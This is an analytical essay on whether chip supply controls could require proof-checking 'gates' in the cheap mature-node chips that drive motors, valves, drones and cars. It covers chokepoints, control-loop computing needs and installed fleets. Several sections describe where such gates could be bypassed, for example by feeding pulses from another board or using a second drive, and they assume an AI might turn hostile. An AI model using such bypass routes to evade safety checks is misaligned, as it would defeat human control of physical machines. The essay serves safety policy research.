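# Can Chip Supply Controls Reach the Older Chips That Run Machines?

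## Proof-checking hardware and the conditions for a supply chokepoint

Proof-checking hardware is a proposed safety device for machines that an AI system or a hostile person might misuse. A circuit inside the machine stores a formal rule, such as a limit on where a drone may fly, and blocks every action until it receives a mathematical proof that the action obeys the rule. Researchers in AI safety have proposed such devices for drones, robots, DNA synthesizers and the chips that run AI itself. A government that wanted to require them would need a way to ensure that machine builders install them. It could try to do this by controlling the supply of chips, since every such machine needs at least one. The United States already restricts who may buy the most advanced AI chips, and it can do so because only a handful of firms make those chips or the tools for them. But most motors, valves and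 vehicles are controlled by cheap chips from older production lines, which many firms in many countries make. Whether supply controls could work for these older chips depends on what the proposal requires of the hardware and on what allowed governments to control AI chips.

### Proofs as permission to act

The proposal comes from *Provably safe systems* (2023) by Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, who runs the research organisation Beneficial AI Research. They assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that roughly matches human abilities in every area, may turn hostile or fall into hostile hands, and that a determined adversary can undo its training to behave well. But an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions, and even a very intelligent AI cannot prove a false theorem. They would therefore require a proof at the point of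 action.

Proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, is software that comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. A provable contract is secure hardware that checks compliance with a specification before it allows an action. It may check a full proof, a cryptographic signature, or a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the checker verify a claim without revealing the prover's secrets. Provably compliant hardware is a physical device governed by a provable contract, such as a lock that opens only for the right key or a graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that trains and runs most AI) that runs only proof-carrying code. The part that matters for supply control is the checking hardware, called a proof gate here. It blocks a machine's action until it has checked a proof, or a signature standing for one, that the action meets a formal rule.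 A certified chip is a chip that contains an approved proof gate.

The gate can be simple because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A formal proof is a string of symbols in which each step must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules. Anyone searching for a proof faces a number of candidates that grows exponentially with length: even an alphabet of two symbols gives 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, strings of length 100. Anyone checking a proof reads it through once, so the work grows only in proportion to the length. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for Metamath, a formal language in which mathematicians can write ordinary mathematics, that takes up 300 lines of Python. People then have to trust the checker and the rule, and can leave the search to an AI that they do not trust at all. (Those checkers run on ordinary computers. What a check costs on a microcontroller,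 a small cheap computer on one chip with its own memory and input and output pins, is a separate question.)

Searching for proofs has become more realistic since 2023. Tegmark (2025) reported in *Provably Safe AI* that AI systems successfully wrote code together with its proof 82 percent of the time in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean.

Critics mostly object to the rule rather than the proof check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a wider family of such schemes, each with a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the system safe given the other two. A talk entitled *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that this only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches the world. How serious this is depends on the rule. In the online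 discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one commenter grants that a program can carry a proof that it will never run two motors in opposite directions at once, but knows of no technique for proving that a program will do no damage to any other system anywhere, and thinks the equivalent for synthetic DNA is harder still. Proof gates therefore look most plausible for narrow physical rules, such as limits on speed or position. Many such rules apply to drones and robot arms, but fewer apply to DNA synthesizers, whose danger lies in what their product does later.

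### Which machines would need a gate

Tegmark and Omohundro are less definite about where the gates should go. The law they describe would require providers of "sufficiently powerful hardware" to ensure that it runs no code without a proof of compliance, which selects devices by computing power. Their finished system would protect "every sensitive device", including DNA synthesis machines and military drones, which selects devices by the harm they can do. For a machine, that harm depends largely on its actuators, the motors, valves, relays and other parts that turn a signal into physical action. A data-centre GPU meets both criteria, but a small drone can fly on a microcontroller that costs a few dollars. A threshold of computing power low enough to cover that chip would also cover the one in a washing machine.

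Tegmark and Omohundro propose gates on other equipment as well as on GPUs, even though ensuring that no GPU ever ran unproved code might be enough to keep dangerous commands from reaching the drone. They put nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first in their order of work, followed by GPUs and the factories that make them. In their example of a terrorist group that uses AI to design and spread a virus, there is a check at each stage, from the design software through the data centre and the DNA synthesizer to the drone.

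Omohundro gives a stronger reason in a 2025 essay in *Regulating AGI*. AI laboratories now distil large models into small ones that run on phones and consumer hardware. He argues that people with untracked computers will run whatever models they like, and that a rule about data-centre chips does not affect them. Harm generally comes when a model acts, so he places the contract between the AI and the software, hardware or network it acts on. The AI submits an action with a proof, and the contract executes the action if and only if the proof is valid. The checking software may run on secure hardware or on a blockchain. He also suggests that drone and robotics companies could block control by any AI that lacks a reliable record of its origin, which would make the machine builder the enforcer instead of the chipmaker.

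This version of the proposal relies more on hardware in the machine itself, and therefore on cheap chips. Omohundro himself raises the difficulty that a device is much harder to secure when an adversary physically possesses it than when it is inside a fenced data centre.

### Nodes, fabs and foundries

A chip starts as a thin disc of very pure silicon, called a wafer, on which a factory builds transistors and wiring layer by layer. For each layer, a machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, a step called lithography. Other machines then etch the pattern into the surface, deposit new material, and clean and inspect the result. According to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), production can require more than a thousand steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals.

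A fab is a chip factory. Some companies, such as Intel, both design chips and run fabs. Others only design chips and leave the manufacturing to a foundry, a company whose fabs make other firms' designs. TSMC, in Taiwan, is the dominant foundry for advanced chips. NVIDIA, which designs most AI chips, has no fabs.

Each generation of chip production technology is called a process node and is named by a number of nanometres (nm). Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the number once gave the smallest feature size on the chip and no longer does, though a smaller number still means more advanced production. They count chips at 7 nm and below as high-end. Mature nodes are 28 nm or larger, although some laws draw the line elsewhere. The most advanced nodes depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, whereas mature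 nodes need only machines that use deep ultraviolet light or older sources, which more than one company sells.

### What gives governments a hold on AI chips

A rule about hardware could apply at any stage between the chipmaking tools and the finished machine, and each stage is a control point. Some control points are also chokepoints, meaning their suppliers are so few and so hard to replace that whoever governs those suppliers can refuse supply or set terms.

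AI chips pass through several supply chokepoints. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines. TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and most AI chips come from versions of its five-nanometre node, which probably only two or three plants support. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. Sastry and colleagues put chip designer NVIDIA's share of data-centre GPUs above 90 percent.

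Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured the concentration of such stages with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all firms. A market with one seller scores 10,000, and a market with four equal sellers scores 2,500. United States agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. EUV lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging (the step that joins processor and memory into one unit) 8,100, and high-bandwidth memory 4,174. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal firms that would produce that score, which is about 1.2 for packaging and 2.4 for memory.

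But a high concentration score is not enough to identify a chokepoint. Akimitsu cites a warning from the economics literature that concentration misleads when analysts define the market too broadly, and argues that it indicates a bottleneck only where buyers cannot find a substitute for the step.

Sastry and colleagues supplied the basis for one. They gave four reasons why computing power is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI, such as data and algorithms. It is detectable, because large AI systems need big, power-hungry data centres. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable, because chips have measurable specifications and inspectors can count them. And its supply is concentrated. They were judging a whole resource. Applied to a single control point, and with their remarks on substitutes and on change over time brought forward,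 their reasons turn into a four-part test:

1. How few suppliers are there?
2. How good are the substitutes for what they sell?
3. How visible are the holders, meaning the firms and people who have the tool, chip or machine in question?
4. How lasting is the hold, before new suppliers appear?

Leading-edge AI chips do well on this test. They have few suppliers, as the shares above show. On substitutes, Sastry and colleagues mention an argument that a fab could make high-end chips without EUV machines, but at a significant loss of efficiency. The holders are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 NVIDIA H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and AI chip production requires fewer than 20 fabs, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

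The answer to the fourth question is more qualified. EUV lithography took decades and billions of dollars to develop, which protects the chokepoint for a while, but China already has a domestic supply chain that produces some notable AI chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats the present concentration of supply as an asset that governments must preserve by keeping chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to comply with a later agreement. Export controls have also leaked. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a judgement that they have been "mostly successful" in curbing the spread of cutting-edge chips, but it also cites documented re-exports through third countries.

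A supply chokepoint weakens as chips get simpler. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of enforcement mechanisms, covers the case in which an agreement has to reach less and less powerful AI chips. According to the taxonomy, tracking chips and restricting their transfer remain effective in that case, but control over fabs weakens because a secret fab that could never make a frontier chip might manage a lesser one. Microcontrollers are far less powerful still. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale AI computing and non-AI computing out of computing governance, as their first guardrail against harms such as loss of privacy. They say that small-scale uses with major risks, such as specialised military AI, probably need other approaches.

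### Denial and conditional supply

Governments can use a chokepoint in two ways. Denial keeps a product from a buyer, as when the Netherlands and the United States stop EUV machines from reaching Chinese fabs. Conditional supply allows the sale but requires every product to have a particular feature. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists both for AI chips: restrictions on equipment and materials, and a mandate that new chips contain governance mechanisms built to specification.

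The most developed plan for conditional supply also concerns AI chips. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple propose adding an auxiliary "guarantee processor" to the chip. Linked into the chip's data path, it could verify claims about how the chip is used and optionally enforce them. An enclosure around the chip would detect tampering, wipe any secrets and disable the chip. Countries could then export AI chips widely, because the conditions would be built into them. Ammann and Dalrymple estimate that a three-year programme costing around $30 million could develop the technology far enough for industry to take over, and they doubt that companies would develop it unprompted.

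Proof gates need both uses of the chokepoint at once, conditional supply and denial, so that certified chips are on sale and uncertified ones are unavailable. If a government achieves only conditional supply, certified chips are sold beside ordinary ones. Careful builders buy the certified chips, but a builder who means to make a dangerous machine, or who merely wants to save money, buys the ordinary ones. If a government achieves only denial, and cuts off ordinary chips before certified ones exist in quantity, the rule stops hospital pumps and lifts along with the drones, and no government would keep it for long.

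A single decision to switch production can both introduce certified leading-edge AI chips and end new supply of uncertified ones, because the same few firms would make both. Where there are many suppliers, a government can order the chipmakers under its authority to build in a gate, and they may all obey, but a machine builder needs only one willing supplier elsewhere with spare capacity and a suitable chip. Whether the order works therefore depends less on the combined market share of the firms that obey than on how much the remaining firms can make and how easily a builder can switch to them.

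Raising the price of uncertified chips will not close that gap. Akimitsu calculates that when an AI input makes up a small share of the final product's cost, raising its price barely changes that cost, so a chokepoint works by cutting off supply. The same reasoning applies to a microcontroller in an expensive machine. If the uncertified chip costs more but stays on sale, a builder who wants it will pay the higher price.

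Conditional supply also requires a gate that works, and there is little evidence for one. In the comments under Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), a post that suggests research projects, Zac Hatfield-Dodds offered odds of up to ten to one that nobody would produce a lock formally proven to be unpickable by the end of 2026. Such a lock would be much simpler than a flight controller. Ben Goldhaber took the other side of the bet, but later put his chance of winning below 10 percent because no relevant project had started in the preceding six months.

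Even a perfect gate in every new chip would not change the machines already in use. In his reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro accepts this and expects a difficult period in which older systems, not designed for verified safety, remain open to attack.

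## Listing the chips that command motors, valves and vehicles

To judge how far a chip rule would reach, into new machines or old ones, we need a list of the chips between a command and the movement it causes. That list includes more than the controller. The order of the chips in the circuit also matters, because a check at one stage may not affect signals that enter at the next.

### From plant computer to motor shaft

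To change the speed of a pump in a waterworks, an operator, or an AI system with the operator's access, enters the new speed on a plant computer. This is an ordinary PC or server that displays the state of the plant and passes on requests. The request travels over the plant network to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that runs one short program over and over, typically every few milliseconds. The program reads the sensors, applies its logic and sets the outputs. It may block the request, for instance because the tank feeding the pump is empty. Otherwise the PLC sends a target speed to the motor drive, which supplies the motor with power.

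Inside the drive, a microcontroller or a digital signal processor (a similar chip designed for fast, repeated arithmetic) compares the target with measurements of the motor's current and often its position. It calculates the voltage that each of the motor's three windings needs and sends out on-off pulses, several thousand a second, whose widths set the average voltage. A three-phase motor usually takes six of these signals. Each has only a few volts and too little current to switch a large transistor quickly, so a gate driver amplifies it to around 15 volts and applies it to the transistor's control terminal, called the gate. Most gate drivers at this power level also isolate the control electronics from the high voltage on the motor side. Six power transistors then connect the windings to a supply of several hundred volts and disconnect them, and the resulting current turns the shaft.

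Other machines use parts of the same chain. A simple valve may need only a PLC output, one transistor and a coil. Electric power steering has a microcontroller, drivers, transistors and a motor, with a sensor on the steering column instead of a plant computer. A typical small drone has a flight controller and four motor controllers, each with its own microcontroller, drivers and transistors.

### Where a proof gate would be hard to bypass

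Each part of the chain acts on whatever signal reaches its input, and most parts cannot identify the chip that sent it. A proof gate can therefore block only the commands routed through it.

A gate in the plant computer achieves little, because many PLCs accept requests from any device on the network that uses the right protocol. A gate in the PLC is more useful because the PLC has the pressure, level and flow readings needed to enforce rules about the plant, such as keeping a valve shut above a certain pressure. But the drive below the PLC will usually also accept a target speed from another controller or from the keypad on its own front panel.

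The drive's microcontroller has the motor's speed and current readings, so it is a good place to check the narrow physical rules for which proof gates look most plausible. But the gate driver accepts pulses from any chip that can produce them, so a different control board could bypass the check.

The gate driver is the last part that could contain any logic. It receives only pulses, with no information about speed or purpose, and each pulse lasts a fraction of a millisecond, too short to check a proof for each one. But it could be designed to pass pulses only while it has a recent signed permission from a checker further up. Many industrial drives already have a cruder version called safe torque off, which blocks the pulses so that the motor produces no torque, whatever the microcontroller does. A signed version would need some digital logic inside a mostly analog chip. Foundries can make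 such chips with BCD (bipolar, CMOS and DMOS) processes, which put analog circuits, digital logic and high-voltage transistors on one piece of silicon.

An ordinary power transistor has three terminals and no logic. It conducts when a voltage appears at its control terminal. Some manufacturers sell drivers and transistors together in one sealed module, and a check built into such a module would leave no exposed input between the check and the motor. Even then, the motor will run on any suitable power supply, including a second drive without a check.

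A rule is easiest to write near the top of the chain, where the information is, and hardest to bypass near the bottom. The best compromise is probably to check the proof in the PLC or microcontroller and enforce the result in the driver. This requires two kinds of certified chip, often from different suppliers.

### Chip types, nodes and prices

Foundries make these chips on wafers of two main sizes, 8-inch (200 mm) and 12-inch (300 mm). The node ranges below draw on Tom's Hardware's *Trailing-edge foundry roadmaps for GlobalFoundries, UMC, and SMIC*, which lists what three large foundries make on each line, and on Boulay's *The next automotive semiconductor cycle*, an analysis from the market-research firm Yole Group. The microcontroller price is a forecast average for 2025 from TechInsights' *McClean Report February 2025* (2025), and the driver-assistance processor price is from Boulay.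 The other prices are only order-of-magnitude figures for large buyers.

| Chip type | Typical node | Wafer | Price | Industry | Vehicles | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller or signal processor | 180–28 nm, newest at 22 nm | 8- and 12-inch | About $1 on average | Motor drives, PLC modules, robot joints | Steering, brakes, windows | Smart meters, pumping stations |
| Gate driver, power-management chip | 350–40 nm | Largely 8-inch | Tens of cents to a few dollars | Motor drives, power supplies | Steering, battery systems | Solar inverters |
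| Silicon power transistor | Old lines; node names hardly apply | Largely 8-inch | Cents to tens of dollars | Motor drives, welders | Electric drivetrains, seat motors | Rail, grid equipment |
| Silicon carbide power transistor | Old lines; node names hardly apply | 6-inch, moving to 8-inch | A few dollars to tens of dollars | High-efficiency drives | Electric drivetrains | Fast chargers |
| Analog and sensor chip | 350–55 nm | 8- and 12-inch | Cents to a few dollars | Current and position sensing | Pressure and speed sensing | Flow and level meters |
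| Secure element (stores cryptographic keys) | 180–90 nm | 8- and 12-inch | Tens of cents to a few dollars | Device identity | Digital keys | Meters, payment cards |
| Driver-assistance processor | As small as 5 nm | 12-inch | Can exceed $100 | Some mobile robots | Lane keeping, automated driving | Rare |

GlobalFoundries makes secure elements, which store keys and can check signatures, on its 90 to 180 nm lines, so this hardware already comes from the same generations as the chips that would need it under a rule about proof gates. Both GlobalFoundries and UMC list microcontrollers among the products of their 22 nm lines, so a rule that covered only mature nodes would miss some of the newest microcontrollers.

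### Why they stay on old lines

Power transistors use older processes for a physical reason. To block 600 volts, a silicon device needs a layer roughly 50 micrometres thick, nearly two thousand times the 28 nm that marks the edge of the mature nodes. The voltage sets that thickness, so finer lithography does not reduce it. Gate drivers must also withstand voltages that would destroy the thin insulation in a modern processor's transistors.

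Analog circuits also gain little from smaller nodes. A circuit that measures a motor's current precisely needs large, closely matched transistors, and a newer process cannot shrink them much without adding noise.

Microcontrollers are mostly digital and would shrink well if not for their memory. They keep their program in on-chip flash memory, which stores charge behind an insulating layer and needs around ten volts to write. UMC offers embedded flash from 350 nm down to 28 nm. At 22 nm, GlobalFoundries uses embedded magnetic memory instead, a change that has allowed some microcontrollers to move below 28 nm.

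Qualification adds further delay. Car makers expect microcontrollers in steering and braking to meet AEC-Q100, a set of stress tests for automotive chips, and ISO 26262, a standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. I-Connect007 reports that TrendForce, a market-research firm, expects TSMC to spread its planned cuts in 12-inch mature capacity over one to three years, partly because customers need that time to retire old products or qualify another foundry. A new design typically reaches mass production nearly a year after its first submission to the foundry. Any chip redesigned to include a proof gate would face the same delays.

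Low chip prices remove most of the incentive to add a proof gate. According to Tom's Hardware, the Chinese foundry SMIC reportedly cut its price for a 28 nm wafer from about $2,500 to $1,500 in early 2025, then raised it by roughly 10 percent later that year. A 12-inch wafer yields somewhat under 7,000 chips of 10 square millimetres, so each chip costs about 22 to 38 cents before packaging and testing. A proof gate that took up an extra square millimetre would add only two to four cents. The main expense would be redesigning and requalifying thousands of products that sell for about a dollar each.

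Foundries may also have little spare capacity for new gate drivers. TrendForce puts average use of 8-inch capacity at the ten largest foundries at nearly 90 percent in 2026, up from around 80 percent in 2025, and expects total 8-inch capacity to keep shrinking through the first half of 2027. Power-management chips and power transistors depend heavily on 8-inch lines. A rule that forced new gate drivers into production soon would add to the load on those lines.

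### Units, revenue and silicon

Trade figures describe this market by the number of chips, the money they bring in or the area of silicon they use. Deloitte's *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook* estimates that the industry sold 1.05 trillion chips in 2025 at an average of $0.74 each. It expects fewer than 20 million generative AI chips in 2026, bringing in about $500 billion, or roughly half of all chip revenue. (Deloitte gives their share of units as 0.2 percent, but 20 million out of 1.05 trillion is about 0.002 percent.)

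Deloitte's estimate of AI output implies that AI processors use about a million 12-inch wafers a year, excluding the accompanying memory. SEMI (2026), the trade association for chipmaking suppliers, reports that 12,973 million square inches of silicon wafer shipped in 2025, equal to about 118 million 12-inch wafers. AI processors therefore account for about half of chip revenue but under 1 percent of the silicon and almost none of the units.

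Revenue can mislead an assessor about direction as well as size. *Global Semiconductor Market grows 26% in 2025 to $796 billion* (2026), from the industry statistics body WSTS, shows that sales of discrete devices, which include individual power transistors, fell slightly in a year of record growth. SEMI reported that wafer shipments rose only 5.8 percent. The boom was in data centres, so it is a poor guide to how many machines gained a motor.

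The market-research firm Omdia estimates 2025 microcontroller revenue at about $22.1 billion, down 0.3 percent, according to heise's *Europe's microcontroller market leaders*. At the forecast average price of $1.01, that is about 22 billion chips. But IC Insights' *Microcontrollers Get a Lift from Automotive After 2021 Rebound* (2022) put 2021 sales at $19.6 billion and the average price at $0.64, which implies about 31 billion chips. Prices must explain part of the gap. They jumped in the shortage and, according to Yole Group's *Microcontrollers Enter a New Growth Cycle as the Market Targets US$34 Billion*, have since fallen only gradually. The rest may come from differing definitions, such as whether a firm counts the chips in smart cards. These figures support only a rough estimate of 20 to 30 billion chips a year.

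Power semiconductors brought in $14 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to TechInsights' *Real-device and market insight behind efficiency, reliability, and scale*, or about $56 billion a year at that rate. TechInsights' *2025 Automotive Power Semiconductor Vendor Share* (2026) puts revenue from those used in vehicles at about $13.2 billion for all of 2025. These revenue figures don't show how many devices a rule would have to cover, because a dollar may come from one power transistor in an electric car or a dozen small ones in toys.

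### Chips in a car, and how long machines last

Boulay counts roughly 900 chips in a typical passenger car in 2025, 93 percent of them on older nodes. More than 700 are power and analog parts, and more than 90 are microcontrollers. Yole's earlier figures, reported in EP&T's *Automotive semis to hit $84B by 2028* (2024), were 850 chips per car worth $540 in 2022 and a projected 1,080 worth $912 by 2028. The chips in an electric car are worth about two to two and a half times as much as those in a combustion car, according to S&P Global (2026), mainly because of the electric car's power electronics.

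American manufacturers report far more, with an average of over 1,700 chips per car in the *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*, a survey by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The two sources may count small discrete parts differently, or the American firms may sell a different kind of car. Either way, an assessor should not mix the two series.

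The world builds roughly 90 million vehicles a year. At 90 microcontrollers each, they would use about 8 billion, more than a quarter of even the higher estimate for all uses. Yet Yole Group's own analyst Tom Hackenberg calls automotive "a small market in terms of units sold". Perhaps Boulay's typical car has more microcontrollers than the average one.

Annual shipments also leave out the machines already in use, whose number depends on how long they stay in service. Factory controllers and drives typically last 10 to 20 years, and the pumps and valves they run can last longer. The average car on American roads is over twelve years old. If a type of machine lasts 15 years and sales hold steady, a rule covering every new one reaches a third of those in use after five years. With a 20-year life, it reaches a quarter. Small drones may last only a few years, so a rule could cover most of the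 drone fleet while older pumps it doesn't cover were still running.

If cars last 15 years and 90 million new ones go on the road each year, about 1.35 billion are in use. Even if the average car has only half as many microcontrollers as Boulay's typical car, about 60 billion chips are already installed without a gate.

### The inventory an assessor needs

The useful unit for an inventory is the path from command to actuator in one kind of machine. For each chip on the path, an assessor needs to record:

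- the signals it acts on, and which other chips could supply them
- whether it has room for a proof gate, and what information a rule could use there
- its node, wafer size, designer and fab
- how many ship each year, at what price, and what share go into this kind of machine
- how long the machine stays in service, and how many spare parts its owners keep

Much of this information is hard to get from the companies that build the machines. In the BIS survey of 97 firms that put chips in their products, 44 percent could not determine whether any of those chips came from a Chinese-owned foundry. One firm said its systems may not record details such as process node and wafer size, because suppliers treat them as confidential. A teardown helps identify each chip's designer, but BIS notes that chips often have nothing on them to show which company fabricated them. An assessor can probably establish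 the order of the chips from design documents and teardowns, but will have much more trouble finding out where they came from.

The most common mistake is to list only the processors. For Boulay's car, that list would include 90-odd microcontrollers and a few larger processors but omit more than 700 power and analog parts. Some of those parts drive the motors, and most of the drivers among them will accept pulses from any chip that can generate them, including phone processors and programmable logic chips, which a list of microcontrollers would omit. A threshold of computing power would also miss the transistors, because they do no computing. Listing every transistor would be no better, since many of the same types are also used in phone chargers and lamps, where they move nothing.

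## Finding the least computing that can run a dangerous machine

The inventory would be much shorter if a rule could exempt the weakest chips. But even an 8-bit microcontroller, which handles numbers eight binary digits at a time, is fast enough to fly a drone or steer a cutting tool, as a short calculation by hand shows.

### What a control loop computes

A feedback control loop measures what a machine is doing, compares the measurement with a target, and corrects the difference, many times a second. If a drone should be level but has tilted two degrees, a sensor measures the tilt, the controller subtracts it from the target to get the error, and the motors on the low side speed up. The loop then repeats with a smaller error.

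The most common way to work out the correction is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which adds three terms:

correction = K<sub>p</sub> × error + K<sub>i</sub> × accumulated error + K<sub>d</sub> × rate of change of error

The first term responds to the present error. The second removes a steady offset, such as one caused by a side wind, and the third damps the swing past the target. An engineer tunes the constants K for the machine.

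Each correction takes about ten operations: one for the error, two to update the accumulated error, two for the rate of change, three multiplications by the constants and two additions. Filtering the sensor signal, capping the output and sharing the correction among the motors roughly doubles that. A drone has three axes of rotation to control, and 1,000 corrections a second is a brisk rate:

3 axes × 20 operations × 1,000 per second = 60,000 operations per second

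If each operation takes 100 clock cycles, the loop uses 6 million cycles a second. An 8-bit chip running at 16 MHz provides 16 million cycles a second, so the loop would take about 38 percent of its time.

The assumption of 100 cycles is a little low. Microchip's *Benchmarks*, which covers the company's 8-bit AVR chips, gives 108 cycles for adding two floating-point numbers (the format for decimals) and 138 for multiplying them on a chip with a hardware multiplier. An even mix of the two brings the load to 7.4 million cycles, or 46 percent. Without the multiplier, the load is 92 percent. Neither figure includes the time to fetch the numbers. A drone also needs trigonometric functions to work out its orientation, and a sine takes 1,653 cycles and one common form of arctangent 2,857. Computing one sine, one cosine and one arctangent in every pass would raise the load on the chip with the multiplier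 to about 85 percent. Programmers who need to reduce the load use whole numbers instead, which these chips handle several times faster.

Drones can fly with fewer than the assumed 1,000 corrections a second. The Crazyflie, a small research drone with four rotors, stabilises itself 500 times a second (500 Hz), according to *Model Predictive Path-Following Control for a Quadrotor* (2025). The 1.05 kg drone in *Quadrotor Experimental Dynamic Identification with Comprehensive NARX Neural Networks* (2023) flew at 250 Hz on a 72 MHz microcontroller. A review, *Modeling and Classical Controller Of Quad-rotor* (2017), puts the slowest workable rate for a drone about 50 cm across at roughly 40 Hz. At 250 Hz, even the version with trigonometry needs about a fifth of the 16 MHz chip's processing capacity.

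Chips of this kind have flown drones. ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot project, supported boards built around a 16 MHz 8-bit processor until its software outgrew them. According to ArduPilot's *DOWNLOADS* page, version 3.2.1 of its multicopter software was the last to fit. In the forum thread *My Opinion of the ArduPilot Platform and APM 2.x HW*, a project member who defended the move to 32-bit chips complained mainly about having too little program memory and RAM. New features probably used up that memory, since the basic control loop needs little.

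### Motors need faster loops

A motor's current changes much faster than a drone's tilt, so the control loop inside a motor drive usually runs 10,000 to 20,000 times a second. The smoothest method, field-oriented control, estimates the rotor's angle and adjusts the current in all three windings to match, which takes trigonometry in every pass.

Texas Instruments (2023) tested this method on an 80 MHz 32-bit microcontroller that switched the motor's power at 15 kHz. Control used 55 percent of the processor, or 44 million cycles a second, which is nearly three times what a 16 MHz chip has. It also used 12.8 KB of program memory and 1.64 KB of working memory. But a slow processor can run the method if the chip has extra circuitry. In Infineon's *Sensorless Field Oriented Control for PMSM Motors* (2007), an 8-bit chip with a built-in unit for rotations and multiplications runs it with 58 percent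 of its processor time. That chip also switches the power at 15 kHz, but recalculates only on every second switching cycle, or 7,500 times a second.

Builders who can accept rougher motion can use methods that need less computing. The same Infineon note describes block commutation, which drives two of the three windings at a time and makes the torque uneven. A brushed motor needs only a voltage, with no calculation. A faster chip also does not always give a faster control loop. The motor controller of Berkeley Humanoid Lite, a humanoid robot, runs at 160 MHz, but the project's *Motor Controller Firmware Execution Timing Information* puts the loop's maximum rate at 12 kHz because reading the position sensor takes 78 microseconds.

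Some machines don't use feedback. Stepper motors turn by a fixed angle for each electrical pulse, so a controller can position a tool by counting pulses. Grbl, free software for three-axis milling machines, runs on a 16 MHz 8-bit chip. It sends up to 30,000 pulses a second and plans speeds up to 18 movements ahead.

### Machines with old computers, or none

Older industrial and medical machines also ran on little computing. The Unimate 500, a robot arm of the late 1970s, had a 16-bit computer with 4K of working memory and 8K of read-only memory, while separate servo circuits corrected the position of each joint. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, ran its treatment software on a minicomputer with 32K of memory, according to *Therac-25 software development and design*. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June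 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries. The danger came from the strength of the beam, which did not depend on the computer's speed.

Other machines had no computer. A 1975 report by the U.S. National Bureau of Standards describes remote manipulators whose operators set the speed of each joint directly. It recommends improving them in four steps, adding a computer only in the third. Even guided weapons have worked without chips. The German V-1 flying bomb of 1944 held its course with gyroscopes, a magnetic compass and compressed air.

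Strictly, a dangerous machine can run with no computing at all, since a person can work it with a lever. Hand-operated machines matter less for proof gates, which are meant to stop commands from an AI or a remote intruder. A machine that takes commands from a computer needs electronics that can receive a number or a signal and switch an output. Practically every microcontroller on sale can do that, so there is no useful threshold of computing power below which a rule could safely stop applying.

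### Acting and deciding

All these loops move a machine towards a target that something else has chosen. Choosing the target can take far more computing. A modest camera that captures 640 × 480 pixels 30 times a second produces about 9 million pixels a second. A vision program that performs 1,000 operations on each pixel, which is low for a neural network, needs about 9 billion operations a second, some 150,000 times as many as the drone's control loop. Planning a route through the scene adds more.

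But the two jobs can run on separate computers. A separate outer controller sends the Crazyflie's inner loop four values: the desired roll, pitch, rate of turn and thrust. At four bytes each and 50 updates a second, that is 800 bytes a second, a tiny load for a radio link. The 2017 review explains that a designer can even move the whole control program to a ground station, which receives the sensor readings and returns the commands. The communication delay then counts toward the drone's limit of about 25 milliseconds per pass.

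Because deciding takes so much computing, there is a good argument, for some machines, for controlling the processors that make the decisions and leaving the cheap chips alone. A fleet of drones that must pick out moving targets without an operator needs a capable processor in every drone or a link to one elsewhere, and a government that controlled those processors could limit the size of the fleet.

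Chip controls work less well where the decision is simple or already made. Opening a valve at the wrong moment takes a single command. Grbl executes a file of movements that other software prepared earlier, perhaps on a laptop that is no longer connected, and a drone can store its whole route before take-off. A person can also make the decisions. A rule about data-centre chips also cannot reach the small models that, as Omohundro points out, already run on phones. Most phone processors come from the same few advanced fabs as AI chips, so controls there could cover new ones, but billions of phones are already in use.

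The computer that decides what the machine does also often lacks the sensor readings needed to enforce a rule about speed, position or pressure. Controls on that computer can make sophisticated attacks harder, but they cannot replace a check at the machine.

### One controller is enough

An offender also needs far fewer microcontrollers than accelerators (chips for AI calculations). One microcontroller can run a machine, but training a frontier AI model takes tens of thousands of accelerators or more working together, so a buyer who obtains fifty could not come close to training one.

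A control that stopped 99.9 percent of sales would let through at most 20,000 generative AI chips in 2026, based on Deloitte's forecast, and a single buyer who collected all of them would have trouble hiding the cluster. The same control would let through 20 million of the 20 billion microcontrollers sold each year, enough for 4 million small drones at five chips each.

This comparison makes AI chip controls look somewhat more effective than they are, because running a model that someone else has trained takes far fewer chips than training one. It also leaves out the motors, batteries and frames that 4 million drones would need. But it does show why a success rate is a poor measure here. For AI chips, an assessor can ask whether any one buyer could gather enough leaked chips. For controllers, the assessor has to ask how many uncertified chips can still be obtained, and whether the harm needs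 one machine or thousands. A rule that only makes it difficult to buy a thousand controllers at once might still be worth having against a swarm, but it would do almost nothing to prevent a single attack on a pumping station.

### What the gate itself costs

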